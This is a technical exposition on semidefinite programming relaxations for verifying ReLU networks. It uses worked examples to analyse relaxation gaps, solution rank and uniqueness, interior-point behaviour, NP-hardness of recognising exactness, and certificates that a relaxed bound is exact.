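$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad Z=Y,\qquad X\le(l+u)x-lu,\qquad G\succeq0 .$$

### Example A: the smallest output of one neuron

Suppose we minimise $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-1,1]$. The exact minimum is 0, attained at every $x\in[-1,0]$. The relaxed minimum is also 0, because the relaxation requires $z\ge0$ and the network's actual input-output pairs are feasible.

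To find the optimal set, put $z=0$ in the constraints. Then $x\le0$, $X\le1$, and the matrix is

$$G=\begin{bmatrix}1&x&0\\x&X&Z\\0&Z&Z\end{bmatrix},\qquad \det G=Z\,(X-x^2-Z).$$

It is positive semidefinite exactly when $0\le Z\le X-x^2$. So the optimal set is a three-dimensional body with coordinates $x$, $X$ and $Z$. The rank-one matrices form a single curve in it, where $X=x^2$ and $Z=0$. Wherever $Z$ lies strictly between its two limits, the matrix has full rank. One such matrix has $x=-\tfrac12$, $X=1$ and $Z=\tfrac14$:

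$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&0\\-\tfrac12&1&\tfrac14\\0&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{bmatrix},\qquad\det=\tfrac18 .$$

This matrix is not an average of runs, because a real neuron's output is never negative, so if its outputs average to zero, they are all zero and so are their squares. Here the output entry is zero, but the entry for the squared output is $\tfrac14$. In the vector picture, $\mathbf z$ has length $\tfrac12$ and is perpendicular to $\mathbf e$. The objective depends only on the coordinate of $\mathbf z$ along $\mathbf e$, so the extra length does not change its value.

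The extracted input, $x=-\tfrac12$, is also correct, since the real neuron outputs 0 there. Any other optimal matrix also gives a correct input, because every optimal matrix has $x\le0$.

Brown and colleagues trace relaxation gaps to constraints that hold for a sum of rank-one parts but not for each part. Example A has such parts but no gap. Every way of splitting the matrix above into rank-one parts includes a part that breaks a constraint, since otherwise the matrix would be an average of runs. There is still no gap because the broken constraint doesn't lower the minimum.

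### Example B: the largest output of two neurons

The next problem is to maximise $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ over $[-1,1]$. The sum equals $|x|$, so the exact maximum is 1, at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The relaxed value of a maximisation problem is an upper bound on the exact value.

Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two hidden values. In the vector picture the second neuron has input vector $-\mathbf x$, which is as long as $\mathbf x$. The upper limit on a relaxed neuron's output gives

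$$z_1\le\tfrac12\big(x+\|\mathbf x\|\big),\qquad z_2\le\tfrac12\big(-x+\|\mathbf x\|\big),\qquad z_1+z_2\le\|\mathbf x\|\le1 .$$

The last step is the input bound $X\le1$. So the relaxed maximum is 1 and the gap is zero.

A matrix is optimal only if all these inequalities hold with equality. Then $\|\mathbf x\|=1$, and each output vector sits at the highest point of its ball:

$$\mathbf z_1=\tfrac12(\mathbf e+\mathbf x),\qquad \mathbf z_2=\tfrac12(\mathbf e-\mathbf x).$$

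The only remaining freedom is the coordinate $x=\langle\mathbf e,\mathbf x\rangle$, which can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. Every entry of the lifted matrix is a linear function of $x$. For example, the entry for $z_1^2$ is $\tfrac12(1+x)$ and the entry for $z_1z_2$ is 0. The optimal set is therefore a line segment. Its ends are the rank-one matrices of the two worst-case runs, $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0,1)$, where the entries stand for $1$, $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$. All matrices between the ends have rank two. The midpoint is

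$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&1&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}.$$

Its first column has $x=0$ and both hidden values equal to $\tfrac12$, which add up to the correct maximum of 1. But when the network runs on $x=0$, both neurons output 0, so the extracted input gives the smallest output on the interval instead of the largest. Elsewhere on the segment, the extracted input $x$ gives a true output of $|x|$, so only the two ends yield a worst-case input.

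In this example, unlike in example A, every optimal matrix is an average of worst-case runs. The value is exact at every point of the segment, but the extracted input is correct only at the endpoints.

### Example C: a unique solution with a gap

Maximise $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-3,0.5]$. The exact maximum is 0.5, at $x=0.5$. The input bound is $X\le1.5-2.5x$, so the relaxed output can be as large as

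$$\tfrac12\Big(x+\sqrt{1.5-2.5x}\Big).$$

Raising $x$ increases the first term but shrinks the allowed length of $\mathbf x$. The derivative is zero at $x=-0.025$, where the square root equals 1.25. The relaxed maximum is then $\tfrac12(-0.025+1.25)=0.6125$, and the gap is 0.1125.

Only one matrix attains this value. The expression is strictly concave in $x$, so no other $x$ does as well. A shorter $\mathbf x$ would lower the output, and $\mathbf z$ must be at the single highest point of its ball. The optimal matrix is

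$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.025&0.6125\\-0.025&1.5625&0.765625\\0.6125&0.765625&0.765625\end{bmatrix}.$$

The solution has rank two because $\mathbf z$ lies in the plane of $\mathbf e$ and $\mathbf x$, and $\mathbf x$ is not parallel to $\mathbf e$. The extracted input is negative, so the real neuron outputs 0 there.

The same calculation works for any interval with $l<0<u$. The relaxed output at $x$ is at most

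$$h(x)=\tfrac12\Big(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\Big),\qquad l\le x\le u .$$

At $x=u$ the square root equals $u$, so $h(u)=u$, the exact maximum. Since $h$ is concave, $u$ is its maximiser if and only if the slope there is not negative:

$$h'(u)=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{l+u}{2u}\right)=\frac{l+3u}{4u}\ge0 .$$

So there is no gap when $l\ge-3u$. When $l<-3u$, the slope at $u$ is negative, and a smaller $x$ gives a larger relaxed output. The maximum is where the square root equals $\tfrac12|l+u|$. Solving for $x$ and substituting gives

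$$\text{relaxed maximum}=\frac{(u-l)^2}{8\,|l+u|},\qquad \text{gap}=\frac{(l+3u)^2}{8\,|l+u|}.$$

With $l=-3$ and $u=0.5$, these are 0.6125 and 0.1125. According to the gap formula, the gap is zero at $l=-3u$ and at first grows only with the square of the distance beyond that point.

Azuma and colleagues prove that the relaxation for one neuron on an interval has a rank-one solution if the centre of the interval plus the bias is nonnegative. With zero bias, this condition is $l\ge-u$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for an exact largest output, which the relaxation gives whenever $l\ge-3u$. The relaxation gives the exact smallest output on every interval, by the argument in example A.

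The relaxation is loosest for neurons that are off for most of their interval. As $u$ shrinks to zero, the relaxed maximum approaches $|l|/8$, so a neuron with inputs in $[-8,0]$, which never switches on, can have a relaxed output of 1. The linear programming relaxation has no gap here, because the triangle's highest point has height $u$. Adding $z\le u$ to the SDP closes its gap.

### What rank and uniqueness establish

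The midpoint in example B and the optimal matrix in example C both have rank two, but the gap is zero in B and 0.1125 in C. The gap is also zero in example A, where the full-rank matrix has rank greater than two. A high rank therefore does not determine whether the relaxation is exact.

Uniqueness on its own doesn't show exactness either. Example C has a single optimal matrix and a positive gap.

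A unique solution of rank two or more proves that the relaxation is loose, because if the gap were zero, the rank-one matrix of a worst-case run would be a second solution. But a single matrix from a solver doesn't show that no other solution exists.

### Ties between worst-case inputs

If the gap is zero and two inputs attain the same worst margin, the solution is not unique, by the averaging argument. In example B, the tie comes from a symmetry of the network. Ties can also come from inactive neurons. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of input space, and if all the neurons that affect the margin are off in one region, the margin is constant there. If that constant is the minimum, every input in the region attains it.

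The condition that the gap be zero is essential. Take the network with two inputs and two neurons

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

which Zhang and colleagues use to plot the feasible sets of two relaxations, and maximise $z_1+z_2$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$. The exact maximum is 2, and every input with $x_1=1$ attains it, whatever $x_2$ is.

For the relaxation, let $\mathbf a=\mathbf x_1+\mathbf x_2$ and $\mathbf b=\mathbf x_1-\mathbf x_2$. The limits on the two outputs add up to

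$$z_1+z_2\le x_1+\tfrac12\big(\|\mathbf a\|+\|\mathbf b\|\big).$$

The input bounds give $\|\mathbf a\|^2+\|\mathbf b\|^2=2\|\mathbf x_1\|^2+2\|\mathbf x_2\|^2\le4$. Two lengths whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$, so the relaxed maximum is at most $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. The relaxation reaches this value when $\mathbf x_1=\mathbf e$ and $\mathbf x_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf e$. These requirements fix every inner product, so the optimal matrix is unique and has rank two.

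Infinitely many inputs tie for the worst case in this network, but the relaxation has only one solution. The averages of the worst-case runs are feasible but not optimal, because their value of 2 is below the relaxation's optimal value. The input extracted from the relaxation's solution is $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, where the real network outputs 2. The relaxation therefore gives a true worst-case input but the wrong value, the reverse of what happens at the midpoint in example B.

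### Inactive neurons

The relaxation can also have more than one solution when there is only one worst input, as when minimising $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$. At the relaxed minimum, both hidden values of example B's network are zero, which forces the coordinate $x$ to be zero. The entry $X$ can still be anything from 0 to 1 because, with both neurons off, neither the objective nor the neurons' constraints penalise the length of $\mathbf x$.

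Example A shows how much $\mathbf z$ can vary when one neuron is inactive. The part of $\mathbf x$ perpendicular to $\mathbf e$ has length $p$, where $p^2=X-x^2$. If $z=0$, then $\mathbf z$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf e$, and the ReLU equation confines it to a sphere of diameter $p$ through the origin. The points on this sphere give every value of $Z$ from 0 to $p^2$. If $p=0$, the sphere is a single point, so $\mathbf z=0$.

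An inactive neuron adds freedom of its own, then, only if its input vector already has a part off the line through $\mathbf e$. For a box of inputs, the size of that part has a simple limit. Subtracting $x^2$ from the input bound gives

$$X-x^2\le(x-l)(u-x)$$

in each coordinate. The right-hand side is zero at both ends of the interval. So if all the extracted coordinates lie at the ends of their intervals, all the input vectors lie along $\mathbf e$. The output vectors of every layer then do so too, and the whole matrix has rank one. An optimal matrix of higher rank must have at least one extracted coordinate strictly inside its interval, as in all the examples above.

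### Inputs and neurons that do not affect the objective

An input $x_2\in[-1,1]$ that no neuron uses has no effect on the margin. In the relaxation, $x_2$ can take any value in this interval, and $X_2$, the variable that replaces its square, can take any value from $x_2^2$ to 1. Adding such an input to a network therefore keeps an exact relaxation exact but gives it infinitely many solutions, most of them of higher rank.

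In the same way, a neuron in the last hidden layer is irrelevant to the margin if it contributes equally to the scores of the true class and the wrong class. It may still affect the margin for another wrong class, so the relaxation of the same network can have a unique solution for one wrong class and many for another.

An irrelevant neuron can also take values that no average of runs would produce. Let $x_1\in[-1,1]$ and $x_2\in[-1,3]$ feed one neuron each, and maximise only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. The exact and relaxed maximums are both 1. The semidefinite relaxation still permits an optimal matrix with $x_2=\tfrac12$ and a relaxed output of $\tfrac54$ for the second neuron, a point above the triangle that contains all averages of real runs. The first column of this matrix is therefore not an average of any runs. Brown and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 rules this out for the completely positive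 program.

The dual multipliers are a separate matter and may or may not be unique. Zhang and colleagues use "non-unique" to describe the multipliers of the doubly nonnegative relaxation, a stronger SDP in which every entry of the lifted matrix must be nonnegative. They do not mean that this relaxation has several optimal matrices.

How often irrelevant inputs spoil uniqueness depends on which variant of the exact problem one relaxes. Zhang minimises the size of the perturbation, and in the vector picture his relaxed objective is

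$$\sum_j\|\mathbf x_j-\hat x_j\mathbf e\|^2 .$$

An input that no neuron uses appears only in this sum, and its term is minimised only by $\mathbf x_j=\hat x_j\mathbf e$, which keeps the input at its original value and its vector on the line. More generally, any part of an input vector that is perpendicular to $\mathbf e$ adds its squared length to the objective, so the slack that leaves the objective unchanged in example A increases it here. The solution may still not be unique. If two adversarial images tie as the closest to the original, a relaxation with zero gap has both of their matrices, and every weighted average of the two, among its solutions.

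## Why some authors require a unique rank-one solution

Zhang requires uniqueness for a computational reason. The standard algorithm for SDPs, the interior-point method, converges to a matrix with the highest rank among the optimal matrices. If a relaxation has more than one optimal matrix, that rank is at least two, so the algorithm does not return a rank-one solution even when one exists. This convergence result is a theorem that holds under certain conditions. Zhang adds that in this case the rank-one solution "cannot usually be found in polynomial time", which is true in the worst case, but "usually" is stronger than the known hardness results support.

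### What an interior-point method returns

The relaxation can be written as minimising $\langle C,G\rangle$ subject to $\langle A_i,G\rangle=b_i$ and $G\succeq0$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. A nonnegative slack variable turns each inequality into an equation, and the slacks can be included in $G$ as extra diagonal entries. The dual problem has multipliers $y_i$ and requires the matrix $S=C-\sum_i y_iA_i$ to be positive semidefinite. Feasible $G$ and $S$ are both optimal when $GS=0$.

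An interior-point method replaces this condition with $GS=\mu I$ for a positive number $\mu$, which it gradually reduces. Equivalently, it minimises $\langle C,G\rangle-\mu\log\det G$. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as any eigenvalue of $G$ approaches zero, so it keeps $G$ away from low-rank matrices. Each $\mu$ has exactly one solution $G(\mu)$, and these solutions form a curve called the central path.

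A short calculation shows why the path ends at maximum rank. Let $G^\star$ and $S^\star$ be any optimal pair, and let $n$ be the number of rows of $G$. The difference $G(\mu)-G^\star$ is orthogonal to every $A_i$, and $S(\mu)-S^\star$ is a combination of the $A_i$, so their inner product is zero. Expanding it gives

$$\langle G(\mu),S^\star\rangle+\langle G^\star,S(\mu)\rangle=n\mu .$$

Both terms on the left are nonnegative, so the second is at most $n\mu$. Substituting $S(\mu)=\mu\,G(\mu)^{-1}$ gives $\langle G^\star,G(\mu)^{-1}\rangle\le n$, which implies that $n\,G(\mu)-G^\star$ is positive semidefinite. This remains true in the limit. If $\bar G$ is the end of the path, then

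$$G^\star\preceq n\,\bar G\quad\text{for every optimal }G^\star ,$$

and no optimal matrix can have higher rank than $\bar G$. If $\bar G$ has rank one, every optimal matrix must be a multiple of it, and since all of them have a 1 in the top left corner, they are all equal to it. This proves the "only if" in Zhang's footnote.

*On the convergence of the central path in semidefinite optimization* (Halická, de Klerk and Roos, 2002) proves that the central path always converges. The limit always lies in the relative interior of the optimal set, away from its edges. It need not be the analytic centre, the point where the determinant (restricted to the block that can be nonzero) is largest, although earlier work claimed that it was. In a four-by-four counterexample, the analytic centre has diagonal entries $0.5$ and $0.5$, but the path converges to a point with entries $0.4$ and $0.6$. The earlier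 claim does hold under strict complementarity, which means that some optimal pair satisfies $\mathrm{rank}\,G+\mathrm{rank}\,S=n$. Without strict complementarity, according to *Limiting behavior of the central path in semidefinite optimization* (2002), the limit is the analytic centre of a certain subset of the optimal set.

These results make it possible to compute what the method returns in the earlier hand examples. Example A minimises $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-1,1]$. Strict complementarity holds there, so the path ends where the product of the determinant and the remaining slacks,

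$$Z\,(X-x^2-Z)\,(-x)\,(1-X),$$

is largest. This happens at $x=-1/\sqrt7\approx-0.38$, $X=\tfrac57$ and $Z=\tfrac27$. The matrix has full rank, but like every optimal matrix in example A it gives a correct worst-case input.

Zhang's concern is justified in Example B, which maximises $|x|$ over $[-1,1]$ with two neurons. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ and swapping the neurons leaves the problem unchanged. Each point of the central path is unique, so this symmetry must leave it unchanged too, which means $x=0$ along the whole path. The method therefore converges to the midpoint of the optimal segment, where the extracted input, $x=0$, does not maximise $|x|$.

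### How hard it is to find a rank-one solution

Lemon, So and Ye (2015) point out in *Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* that finding a minimum-rank solution of an SDP is NP-hard, because the problem includes, as a special case, finding the solution of a linear system with the fewest nonzero entries. This result doesn't settle Zhang's claim, which concerns relaxations known to have a rank-one solution.

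Work on the MaxCut problem is more relevant. Its standard relaxation replaces each vertex's label $\pm1$ with a unit vector. Delorme and Poljak proved in the 1990s that deciding whether this relaxation has the same optimal value as the original problem is NP-complete for graphs with weighted edges. Their reduction starts from a problem about sums of integers and does not establish hardness when the weights are small. They left the unweighted case open. Bhardwaj (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Recognizing SDP Exactness for the Maximum Cut Problem* that this case is also NP-complete.

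Bhardwaj's proof starts from a logical formula whose clauses each contain four variables. A clause is satisfied unless all four have the same value. Each variable becomes a vertex, and each clause adds two more vertices and all 15 possible edges among these two and its four variables. A cut can include at most 9 of these edges, which requires splitting the six vertices three against three. If the four variables are all on one side, the best split is four against two, which cuts 8 edges. The relaxation always reaches 9 per clause by giving the variables mutually perpendicular unit vectors and giving both extra vertices minus half the sum of the clause's four vectors, so that the six vectors add up to zero. The relaxation gap is therefore the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

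In this construction, the relaxed optimum is known in advance. Bhardwaj shows that recognition remains NP-complete even when the input includes exact optimal solutions of the relaxation and its dual. The only difficulty is determining whether a rank-one matrix attains the same value.

Zhang's claim is about finding a solution, not deciding whether the relaxation is exact, but for MaxCut a fast algorithm for the first would also give one for the second. Suppose an algorithm found a rank-one solution in polynomial time whenever one existed. One could run it up to its time limit, then check in polynomial time whether its output is a cut that attains the relaxed optimum. This would decide exactness, which is NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

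The canonical relaxation of a ReLU network has the same difficulty. This can be shown by adapting Bhardwaj's clauses, in a construction that is again a hand calculation. Take one input in $[-1,1]$ for each variable and two more for each clause, $N$ inputs in all. Let $\sigma_j$ be the sum of the six inputs that belong to clause $j$, and maximise

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^N|x_k|-\sum_j|\sigma_j(x)| .$$

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, so the network has one hidden layer, and all its weights are 0, 1 or $-1$. The network reaches the value $N$ only if every input is $\pm1$ and every $\sigma_j$ is zero. The two extra inputs can cancel the sum of the four variables unless all four are equal. So the exact maximum is $N$ if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

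The relaxed maximum is $N$ for every formula. It is at most $N$ because example B's bound limits each relaxed $|x_k|$ to 1 and the subtracted outputs are nonnegative. It reaches $N$ when all the inputs have the same unit vector $\mathbf f$ perpendicular to $\mathbf e$. Each $|x_k|$ then has a relaxed value of 1, and the vector for $\sigma_j$ is $6\mathbf f$, which has no component along $\mathbf e$, so its two neurons can output zero. Deciding whether the canonical relaxation is exact in value is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and finding a rank-one solution amounts to finding a satisfying assignment.

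Under Zhang's definition, none of these relaxations is tight, because the solution built from $\mathbf f$ has rank two whether or not the formula is satisfiable. His definition has the advantage that one can test for tightness numerically, because an interior-point method converges to the rank-one solution when the relaxation has no other solutions. There is no comparable general test for value tightness unless P = NP.

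However, these results concern the worst case and do not show that rank-one solutions are usually hard to find in relaxations of trained networks. Bhardwaj notes that even for MaxCut, exactness is easy to decide on any class of graphs where a maximum cut is easy to compute, such as planar graphs.

### Ways of reaching a rank-one solution

One simple remedy is to change the objective slightly so that only one solution is optimal. In example B, the objective becomes $|x|+\varepsilon x$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The relaxed maximum is then $1+\varepsilon$, and only the rank-one matrix with $x=1$ attains it. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the optimum is at $x=-1$ instead. In example A, minimising $z+\varepsilon x$ with $\varepsilon>0$ gives $x=-1$. The input bound then gives $X=1=x^2$, so the matrix has rank one.

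Whether a small change to the objective removes the high-rank solutions depends on its direction. In example A, minimising $z-\varepsilon x$ instead, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, moves the optimum to $x=0$, which is inside the interval. There $X$ can still take any value from 0 to 1, so high-rank solutions remain. When minimising $|x|$, neither direction helps, because the only worst-case input is $x=0$ and adding $\varepsilon x$ with either sign leaves it there. Adding a small multiple of $X$ works in this case because it penalises the length of the input vector and forces $X=0$.

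No choice of perturbation is reliable for every relaxation. *On exactness of SDP relaxation for the maximum cut problem* (Bhardwaj, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of graphs on which the MaxCut relaxation is exact but has optimal matrices that are not averages of rank-one solutions. A hyperplane separates such a matrix from all the averages. Perturbing the objective toward that matrix along the hyperplane's normal gives it a better value than every rank-one solution, so the relaxation and the original problem no longer have the same optimal value.

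Rank reduction starts from the matrix that the solver returned. Factor it as $G=VV^\top$, where $V$ has $r$ columns, and look for a nonzero symmetric $r\times r$ matrix $\Delta$ with

$$\langle A_i,V\Delta V^\top\rangle=0\quad\text{for all }m\text{ constraints}.$$

The matrix $V(I+t\Delta)V^\top$ then satisfies the constraints for every $t$ that keeps it positive semidefinite. It also remains optimal, because $SV=0$ at the optimum and the objective matrix is $S$ plus a combination of the $A_i$. Increasing or decreasing $t$ until an eigenvalue reaches zero lowers the rank. Since $\Delta$ has $r(r+1)/2$ free entries, the procedure can always continue while this number exceeds $m$. It therefore ends with a matrix that satisfies

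$$\frac{r(r+1)}2\le m ,$$

a bound due to Barvinok and Pataki. It guarantees rank one only if there are at most two constraints. A network with 784 inputs in a box and one layer of 200 ReLUs has 1385: one per input, three per neuron, and one for the top left entry. The guaranteed rank is 52.

Lemon and colleagues report that rank reduction often works well in practice although it may miss the minimum rank. In example B it reaches rank one, because moving in either direction along the optimal segment leads to one of its ends. In example A it can get stuck at

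$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&0\\-\tfrac12&1&\tfrac34\\0&\tfrac34&\tfrac34\end{bmatrix},$$

which has rank two. This matrix is a corner of the optimal set, meaning that no segment within the set passes through it, so there is no direction in which to continue.

Other algorithms avoid high rank from the start. The method in *A Relaxed Interior Point Method for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming Problems* (Bellavia, Gondzio and Porcelli, 2019) forces every iterate to be nearly low-rank. Such iterates can't satisfy the usual optimality conditions exactly, so the method solves a least-squares problem to satisfy them approximately.

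Zhang uses low-rank factorisation, which writes the lifted matrix as a thin matrix times its transpose and optimises the thin matrix. In his version, every vector has two coordinates, one along $\mathbf e$ and one perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular coordinates of the inputs are zero at a local optimum that satisfies the first- and second-order conditions, the solution has rank one and is globally optimal. He reports that the algorithm "consistently succeeds whenever the relaxation is tight", but acknowledges that it could get stuck at a local minimum. By "tight" he means that the solution is unique, so his observation doesn't cover relaxations with several solutions. In example B, every optimal matrix has rank at most two, so a factorisation with two coordinates could stop anywhere on the segment.

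### What happens when the data change slightly

Trained weights and pixel values are rounded numbers, so it matters whether the relaxation stays exact when they change slightly. Suppose that in example A we minimise $z-\delta Z$ for a small positive $\delta$, so that a larger squared output lowers the objective. The exact minimum is still 0, but the relaxation allows $x=z=0$ and $X=Z=1$, which gives $-\delta$. There is therefore a gap of $\delta$, however small $\delta$ is.

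That objective is quadratic, so it is not a margin. A second layer produces the same effect with a linear one. Let $w=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and minimise $z-\delta w$ with $0<\delta<1$. In the real network $w=z$, and the minimum is 0. In the relaxation, the vector $\mathbf z$ can have length 1 and no component along $\mathbf e$, and the second neuron can then output $\tfrac12$. The gap is $\delta/2$. Bounding the hidden neuron by $0\le z\le1$ adds the constraint $Z\le z$, which reduces the gap to

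$$\frac{\delta^2}{8(2-\delta)} .$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the gap is 0.05 without the bound and about 0.0007 with it.

A unique rank-one solution can be more robust to changes in the objective. Adding $\varepsilon x$ to example A's objective makes $x=-1$ the only solution. If we then subtract $\delta Z$ as before, the same matrix remains optimal as long as $\delta\le\varepsilon/2$. For somewhat larger $\delta$, the gap is $(2\delta-\varepsilon)^2/(4\delta)$, which grows from zero as $\delta$ increases past $\varepsilon/2$.

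The relaxation stays tight under small enough changes in the data if it and its dual are strictly feasible and every optimal dual matrix $S$ has rank $n-1$. Here $n$ is the size of the lifted matrix $G$ without the slacks. After such a change, the new optimal dual matrices are close to the old ones, so their $n-1$ positive eigenvalues stay positive, and the condition $GS=0$ then forces $G$ to have rank at most one. A unique rank-one solution is not enough by itself. When one maximises a single neuron's output over $[l,u]$, the relaxation at $l=-3u$ has a unique rank-one solution and no gap, but any further decrease in $l$ opens a gap. The rank condition fails at $l=-3u$ because $G$ has three rows but $S$ has rank one instead of two.

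Even without this rank condition, if the optimal matrix is unique, a small change in the data moves it only slightly, though its rank may rise. In example B, by contrast, changing the sign of $\varepsilon$ moves the extracted input from 1 to $-1$, however small $|\varepsilon|$ is.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the MaxCut relaxations of three graphs on the same six vertices. The first relaxation is exact but has several solutions. Moving one edge makes the solution unique, and then deleting another edge makes the relaxation inexact. This does not contradict stability under small changes, because deleting an edge is a large change that takes its weight from 1 to 0.

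### When the relaxation has no interior

Every matrix on the central path is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), so the path exists only if the relaxation is strictly feasible. Without strict feasibility, the theorem behind Zhang's footnote doesn't apply. Ueda and colleagues call the loss of strict feasibility in deep networks *interior-point vanishing*.

They measure it as the largest $\lambda$ for which some feasible matrix has all its eigenvalues at least $\lambda$. On MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, the average $\lambda$ fell from about $2\times10^{-5}$ for two layers to $8\times10^{-8}$ for six and $4\times10^{-9}$ for eight. At ten layers it was slightly negative, which they attribute to numerical error. The solver finished on only 18 per cent of the instances at ten layers and on none at sixteen.

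Solvers can also fail in practice when strict feasibility does not hold. A primal-dual interior-point method stops when the objective values of the relaxation and its dual are nearly equal, but without strict feasibility the two optimal values may differ. Even when they agree, small rounding errors can produce large errors in the solution.

Ueda and colleagues identify two possible causes. The first is a neuron whose upper bound is zero, which forces its diagonal entry in the lifted matrix to be zero, so the matrix cannot be positive definite. But they delete such neurons before solving. A neuron that never switches on may remain because its computed bound is positive, but then the bound doesn't force the diagonal entry to be zero. The second is a neuron with very small incoming weights and bias, which they prove limits the smallest eigenvalue. If this were the main cause, rescaling the weights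 should help, but it barely did.

They tested five remedies on networks with 20 neurons per layer and full-size MNIST images. One removes the bounds on hidden neurons, and another lets the ReLU equation be off by 0.01. A third replaces the ReLU constraints with those of a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The other two rescale the matrix or the weights. For comparison, they ran the canonical relaxation and LayerSDP, which exploits the layer structure and adds linear constraints. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the solver brought the two objective values within $10^{-6}$ of each other.

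| Layers | Canonical | LayerSDP | No hidden bounds | Looser ReLU equation | Leaky ReLU | Either rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 88 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The two existing methods failed on 41 per cent of all the problems, including those with fewer layers. The remedies solved 88 per cent of the problems where those methods failed, and removing the hidden bounds is enough to reach that figure.

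Ueda and colleagues conclude that hidden bounds are harmful and contribute little to the quality of the relaxation. Their evidence on quality is weaker than their evidence on solvability, because they compared optimal values only on problems that every method solved. This excludes all networks with twelve or more layers and nearly all with ten. Their conclusion also conflicts with that of Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that the relaxation fails on most test images without these bounds. In the two-layer example above, removing a bound turns a negligible gap into a substantial one.

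It is also unclear how far the problem extends to the networks that other researchers use as benchmarks. Ueda and colleagues tested four of these, using ordinary arithmetic and one instance per network. A nine-layer network gave $-1.8\times10^{-4}$, but two of the three two-layer networks gave positive values of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $1\times10^{-4}$. Both positive values are larger than the average for the small two-layer MNIST networks, on which the high-precision solver finished 98 per cent of the time.

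A more direct remedy is facial reduction, which rewrites an SDP without an interior as a smaller, equivalent SDP with one. Unlike removing constraints, this would preserve the relaxation's optimal value. Ueda and colleagues did not test it because each step requires solving another SDP and may introduce its own numerical errors.

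## How to certify that a relaxed optimum is exact

A solver for the relaxation returns a matrix and a list of multipliers. An optimality certificate proves that the matrix is optimal for the relaxation, while an exactness certificate proves that the relaxation and the exact problem have the same optimal value. The two are easy to confuse because papers on low-rank methods use "globally optimal" to mean optimal for the relaxation.

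### Why optimality for the relaxation is not enough

An optimality certificate rests on an algebraic identity. Let $v$ list the number 1, the input and the neuron values, and let $\beta$ be the lower bound to prove. The identity has the form

$$\text{margin}(v)-\beta=\sum_i y_i\,g_i(v)+v^\top Sv .$$

On every run of the network, $g_i$ is nonnegative if it represents an inequality constraint and zero if it represents an equality. The multipliers $y_i$ of the inequalities are nonnegative, and the dual matrix $S$ is positive semidefinite. Every term on the right-hand side is therefore nonnegative, so every run has a margin of at least $\beta$.

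The same identity bounds the relaxation's optimal value when the entries of the lifted matrix $G$ replace the products. The term $v^\top Sv$ becomes $\langle S,G\rangle$, which is nonnegative because $S$ and $G$ are positive semidefinite. If a feasible $G$ makes every term on the right zero, its objective value is $\beta$ and it is optimal.

Example C shows that such a certificate can coexist with a gap. The problem there was to maximise $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-3,0.5]$, and the relaxed maximum was 0.6125. A hand calculation gives the certificate

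$$0.6125-z=0.2\,(x+3)(0.5-x)+0.8\,z(x-z)+0.2\,(1.25+x-2z)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is nonnegative on the interval, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the third is a square. This proves that no feasible matrix has an objective value above 0.6125, and the rank-two matrix found earlier attains that value. But the exact maximum is 0.5, at $x=z=0.5$. At that point the first two terms vanish and the square equals 0.1125, which is the full difference between the relaxed and exact maxima.

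An exactness certificate therefore needs both a valid bound and a run of the network that attains it. There are several ways to look for such a run.

### Running the network on the extracted input

The simplest method is to take the input from the first column of the matrix, run the network on it and compare the resulting margin with the bound. The exact minimum lies between the two, so if they are equal, the relaxation is exact. The matrix can have any rank and need not be optimal, as long as the bound is valid.

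The comparison must use the network's actual output at the extracted input. The first column also contains relaxed values for the hidden neurons, but computing the objective from those only gives the relaxation's value again. At the midpoint of example B's optimal segment, the relaxed value is 1, while the network's output at the extracted input $x=0$ is 0.

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) call a bound tight if some input attains it. They point out that a verifier with tight bounds is complete, because it either rules out adversarial examples or finds one.

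If the two numbers differ, the relaxation gap is at most their difference and may be zero. At the midpoint of example B, the difference is 1 and the gap is 0. In the two-input network whose relaxed maximum was $1+\sqrt2$, the extracted input gives the true maximum of 2, so the gap equals the difference of 0.41. Because the numbers differ in both cases, comparing them cannot show whether the relaxation is exact.

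Any other input that attains the bound also certifies exactness, so a natural next step is a gradient-based attack starting from the extracted input. In example B, an attack that starts exactly at $x=0$ doesn't move, because software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be zero. From any other starting point it climbs to $1$ or $-1$, where the output equals the bound. If the relaxation is exact, some input attains the bound, but by the hardness results above, no fast method finds one in every case unless P = NP.

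### Testing for rank one

If an optimal matrix has rank one, the input extracted from it is a worst-case input, so running the network on that input also certifies that the relaxation is exact. Running the network can also certify exactness when the rank test fails. In example A, every optimal matrix gives a correct worst-case input, but most have rank two or three.

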